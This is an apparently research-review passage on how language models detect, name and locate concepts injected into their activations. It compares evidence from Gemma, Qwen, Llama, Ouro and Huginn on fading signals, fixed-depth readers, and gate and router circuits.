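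The other half of Hahami and colleagues' explanation is that the injected disturbance fades. After the injection, the residual stream gradually returned towards its normal course, and the part of the disturbance along the injected direction shrank exponentially. They argue that this recovery helps to wipe out late injections before they can affect the answer.

Fading should weaken early injections most, because they pass through more layers before the model reads them. Suppose the signal halves every five layers and the model reads it at layer 17. An injection at layer 2 arrives with one eighth of its strength, while one at layer 12 arrives with half. Fading could help explain why early injections fail in free reports, but not why late ones fail in localization, where the injections that fade longest work best.

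The information can also survive when the component along the original direction shrinks. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa on models fine-tuned to detect steering. In those models, successive layers rotated different injected vectors towards one shared direction. Hahami and colleagues' measure would show a loss in such a model even as the signal became easier to report.

### Does more computation after the injection help?

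Looped transformers allow a more direct test. They run the same block of layers several times before producing each word, so an injection in an early loop gets far more processing than one in the last loop. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) repeated Lindsey's test on Ouro, a family of small looped models. The 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so an injection in the first loop is followed by 144 more layer runs than one at the same layer in the fourth.

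Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for 50 concepts in each loop, at 80% of the block's depth, and tested every combination of extraction loop and injection loop. They ran 64 trials per concept and subtracted the false positive rate from the detection rate.

Ouro detected injections better when it ran more loops in total. But it was also more likely to notice an injection made closer to the final loop, and its naming improved only when the injection was in the final loop. If performance depended on how much processing followed the injection, earlier injections should have been easier to detect and name. The crossed design also makes it unlikely that the final loop did best just because its vectors were better.

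The result for noticing is harder to explain away than the result for naming, which is weaker evidence whenever the injection is close to the output. However, Chen and colleagues ran Ouro with up to eight loops, and its developers trained it with four, so the longest runs took the model outside its normal range.

Hahami and colleagues cite the same paper to support their account, as evidence that extra processing improves self-reports. In one of its experiments, Ouro did get better with more loops at judging whether answers were safe or mathematically correct, but the injection experiment suggests the opposite.

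Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, offer a possible reason. They changed a concept in the middle of Ouro's computation, for instance by replacing one country with another, and checked whether the final answer changed to match. When they kept the change in place from loop 2 to loop 4, the answer followed it in 38% of cases. Changing a single loop worked less well:

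| Loop with the changed concept | Answer followed the change | What happened in the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | the new answer rose to a median rank of 7, then fell to 44 as the old one recovered |
| 3 | 29% | probably a mixture of the two |
| 4 | 25% | the old answer already ranked first, and the new one rose only to a median rank of 11 |

Later loops recompute the answer from the text, which undoes an early change. A late change has less effect because the answer has already settled. Together these effects would produce a peak in the middle, much like the one in the sweeps. With 192 trials per condition, though, each rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the order of loops 3 and 4 is uncertain. The task also didn't require Ouro to detect any change.

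In Huginn, Wang and Reid's other looped model, a signal can disappear quickly. Their setup runs a core of four layers 16 times and feeds the encoded input back in at every pass. When they cut off this input halfway through in one test, the correct answer's median rank went from 11 just before the cut to 2,749 one pass later. Until then, Huginn had been renewing the answer from the input. An injected concept has no counterpart in the input, so nothing would renew it. An ordinary transformer doesn't feed its input back in this way, but its layers can also draw repeatedly on the text through attention, which might weaken an injected concept that the text doesn't support.

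Wang and Reid also tested injected concepts. In Ouro, 31% of the concepts became the model's top answer. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100, and in Qwen3.6 27B, an ordinary transformer, the best reached rank 173. They attribute Ouro's result to its training, which makes the state at the end of every loop directly readable as words. But Ouro also runs 192 layers per word, compared with 68 for Huginn and 64 for Qwen, so processing depth could explain this difference just as well.

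### How Gemma 3 27B turns an injection into a "yes"

The best evidence for a fixed reader comes from Macar and colleagues, who analyzed the detection mechanism in Gemma 3 27B. They used activation patching, a standard technique that replaces a component's output with its output from a different run. If detection falls when a component's output is reset to its average across runs without injection, the component contributes to detection.

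Attention contributed little. Resetting the attention of a whole layer barely changed detection, and none of the 50 most promising individual heads carried much of the signal. The MLP at layer 45, or 73% of depth, mattered most. When the concept was injected at layer 37, resetting this MLP cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. It was also the only component that significantly raised detection when Macar and colleagues copied its output from a run with an injection into a run without one.

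When they repeated the search with injection at layer 29 rather than layer 37, the layer 45 MLP again produced the largest drop. If the model needed a set number of layers to process the injection, the critical component should have moved to somewhere near layer 37 instead of staying at layer 45. This compares only two injection layers in one model, but no other experiment tests the two readings so directly.

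The mechanism has two stages. In the first, a very large number of MLP features, which Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers, respond to the injected vector. Each responds to disturbances in one preferred direction and becomes more active as the injection gets stronger. Some match the concept, such as a feature for geological terms when the concept is granite, while others respond to interjections and informal phrases. When the vector is injected at layer 37, evidence carriers are most common at layer 38.

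In the second stage, the evidence carriers suppress features that Macar and colleagues call gates, which support a default "no" and are spread over layers 45 to 61. The most important gate is in the layer 45 MLP. It is most active without an injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whichever way the vector points. When Macar and colleagues switched off its evidence carriers during an injection, its activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950.

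The gate's response explains why the model needs at least some computation between the injection and the reader. Let *x* be the size of the injection along some direction, positive or negative. A single feature that reads *x* directly can fall when *x* is positive, but it will then rise when *x* is negative. Two carriers solve the problem:

*c*₁ = max(0, *x*)  and  *c*₂ = max(0, −*x*)

gate = max(0, *g* − *c*₁ − *c*₂) = max(0, *g* − |*x*|)

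Here *g* is the gate's activity without an injection. If *g* is 3, the gate's activity is 1 for both *x* = 2 and *x* = −2. The real circuit has far more carriers and directions, but there too something has to detect the disturbance before the gate can respond to it in both directions. An injection just below layer 45 would leave almost no layers for that step.

This resembles a mechanism Lindsey had suggested for Claude, a detector that responds when activations depart from their expected values. He noted that one MLP layer could do this if the expected values were fixed, but that the real mechanism must be more complicated because they depend on the prompt.

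Detection depends only partly on the layer-45 MLP. Without that MLP's response, the detection rate was still 24.2%, so more than half of detection came through other components. Because the gates continue up to layer 61, injections after layer 45 could still suppress some of them, and detection should decline gradually with depth instead of stopping abruptly. Resetting the gates lowered forced identification only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so detecting an injection and naming the concept mostly rely on different components.

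The trained bias vector gives a stronger reason to doubt that the reader's position alone sets the shape of the curve. With the vector in place, the main gate was already suppressed, and the features that seemed to matter most were in later layers. If only the reader's position mattered, detection should have improved most for later injections, but it still varied with injection depth in much the same way. Macar and colleagues identified the later features with an attribution method, which estimates each feature's contribution, so the reader may have shifted less than the method suggests. If it did shift that much, something besides its position must shape the curve.

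### Gate heads and router heads in three smaller models

Zou and colleagues found that two groups of attention heads perform the readout in their ten-token localization task. *Gate heads* influence whether the model reports a position or answers "none", and *router heads* influence which position it reports.

| Model | Layers | Injection layer | Layers searched for gate heads | Layer with the router heads |
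|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 36 | 3 (8%) | 17–23 (47–64%) | 24 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0 | 13–16 (41–50%) | 17 (53%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 0 | 21–28 (44–58%) | 29 (60%) |

The router heads are at 53% to 67% of depth, close to where free reports work best in Claude and Gemma. But the best injection layers are at or near the bottom of the network, 17 to 29 layers below the routers. So even if a model reads out the concept around two thirds of the way through, the best layer for injecting it may be elsewhere.

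To find the gate heads, Zou and colleagues trained a selection procedure to pick the 32 heads (about 3% to 4% of the total) that together most influenced whether the model reported a position. Copying these heads' outputs from an injected run into a clean run made the model report positions more often, and the reverse made it answer "none" more often. The researchers chose which layers to search, which could have determined where the heads were found. But when they widened the search in Gemma to layers 12 to 27, 27 of the 32 heads selected for one direction, and 30 of the 32 for the other, were still in layers 21 to 27.

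Zou and colleagues found the routers with less searching, by resetting one head at a time and recording how much accuracy fell. Resetting most heads made almost no difference, and the largest drops came from one or two heads in a single layer. When they forced these heads to attend to a different candidate, the models tended to report that candidate instead, though less consistently in Gemma.

The crossed-patching test started with a run without any injection, then replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another.

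| Model | Reported the gate heads' position | Reported the router heads' position | Each other position, on average | "None" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% | about 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% | about 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% | about 39% |

The last column is what remains after subtracting the two named positions and the eight others. When the models gave a position, it was usually the one from the router heads. The gate heads had little influence on which position the models gave, but they affected whether the models gave one at all. With the gate heads reset to their clean outputs, the models often answered "none" even when the router heads still carried the right position.

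The routers' attention patterns also suggest why injection has to come well before them. After an injection, the routers attend more to the next token than to the injected one. The disturbance therefore has to spread to the next token, which takes at least one attention layer, before the routers can pass it on to the final position. Injecting at the layer just below the routers would leave no attention layer in which this could happen. As in the larger Gemma model, the readout happens at a fixed depth, but the signal needs some processing before it gets there.

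However, Zou and colleagues studied the heads with only one injection layer per model, so they did not check whether the same heads matter when the injection moves. Macar and colleagues did check this for the layer 45 MLP. The heads that Zou and colleagues studied could therefore be at a fixed distance from the injection within each model, though that distance would differ between models, since the gaps are 17, 21 and 29 layers.

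Attention heads can matter a lot here but little for detection in Gemma 3 27B because only localization depends on attention to carry the signal to the answer. Zou and colleagues also didn't examine MLPs, so the circuit they found may be incomplete.

### A fixed reader that the signal has to reach

These results fit an account that combines both explanations, in which the model has a reader at a particular depth. The injection must come enough layers before the reader for the intermediate steps to happen, and the signal must still be strong enough and in a usable form when it arrives. The following invented figures show how this can produce a peak, assuming a reader at layer 45 and a signal that loses 5% of its strength per layer.

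| Injection layer | Layers to the reader | Signal that survives | Intermediate steps completed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| 21 | 24 | 29% | 100% | 29% |
| 37 | 8 | 66% | 90% | 60% |
| 44 | 1 | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| 50 | already past it | – | – | 0% |

If fading and a fixed reader were the only factors, the best layer for injection would be 44, directly below the reader. The need for intermediate steps moves the peak to an earlier layer. On this account, remaining computation still matters, but only the computation between the injection and the reader, and a few layers of it may be enough.

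Poor early vectors would produce the same rise as fading, and they seem the more likely cause in free reports. In the models that Zou and colleagues tested, signals injected at layer 0 or layer 3 reached routers 17 to 29 layers later and gave the best results of any injection layer, so fading can't have been severe there. Those injections had three to six times the norm of the original activation, and weaker ones might not last as well. Early vectors could still be poor, since a vector good enough to mark a position may not be good enough for the model to name the concept.

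Results from OLMo 3 32B also suggest that the form of the injected signal may matter more than whether it survives. When Rubin and colleagues moved the injection from layer 0 to layer 6, the model's accuracy fell by more than half, although the move removed only 6 of the 63 layers after the injection. Fading of the signal can't explain the loss, because the signal injected at layer 6 passed through fewer layers. Rubin and colleagues note that a probe can recover the location even when the model's answer is wrong, so the signal may have survived in a form that was harder for the model to use.

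Zou and colleagues compared concepts that their models located well with concepts that they located badly. They found a similar pattern, in which the signal's match with the heads that read it made more difference than its size. An attention head scores each earlier token by comparing a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from the earlier one, the key. The injection's main effect on the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the well-located concepts. But the part of that effect that the gate heads' queries picked up was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large, mainly because the effect pointed in a direction closer to the query.

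Where reports are read out probably depends on training rather than architecture. Macar and colleagues found that in the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the main gate responded much more weakly to injections, and no single MLP stood out as layer 45's does in the finished model. The small Llama model that learned to locate injections well past its middle layers also shows that training can extend the range of depths that work. If training determines where reports are read out, the relative depth could differ considerably between models, which is one possible reason Llama 3.1 405B does best with much earlier injections than Gemma or Claude.
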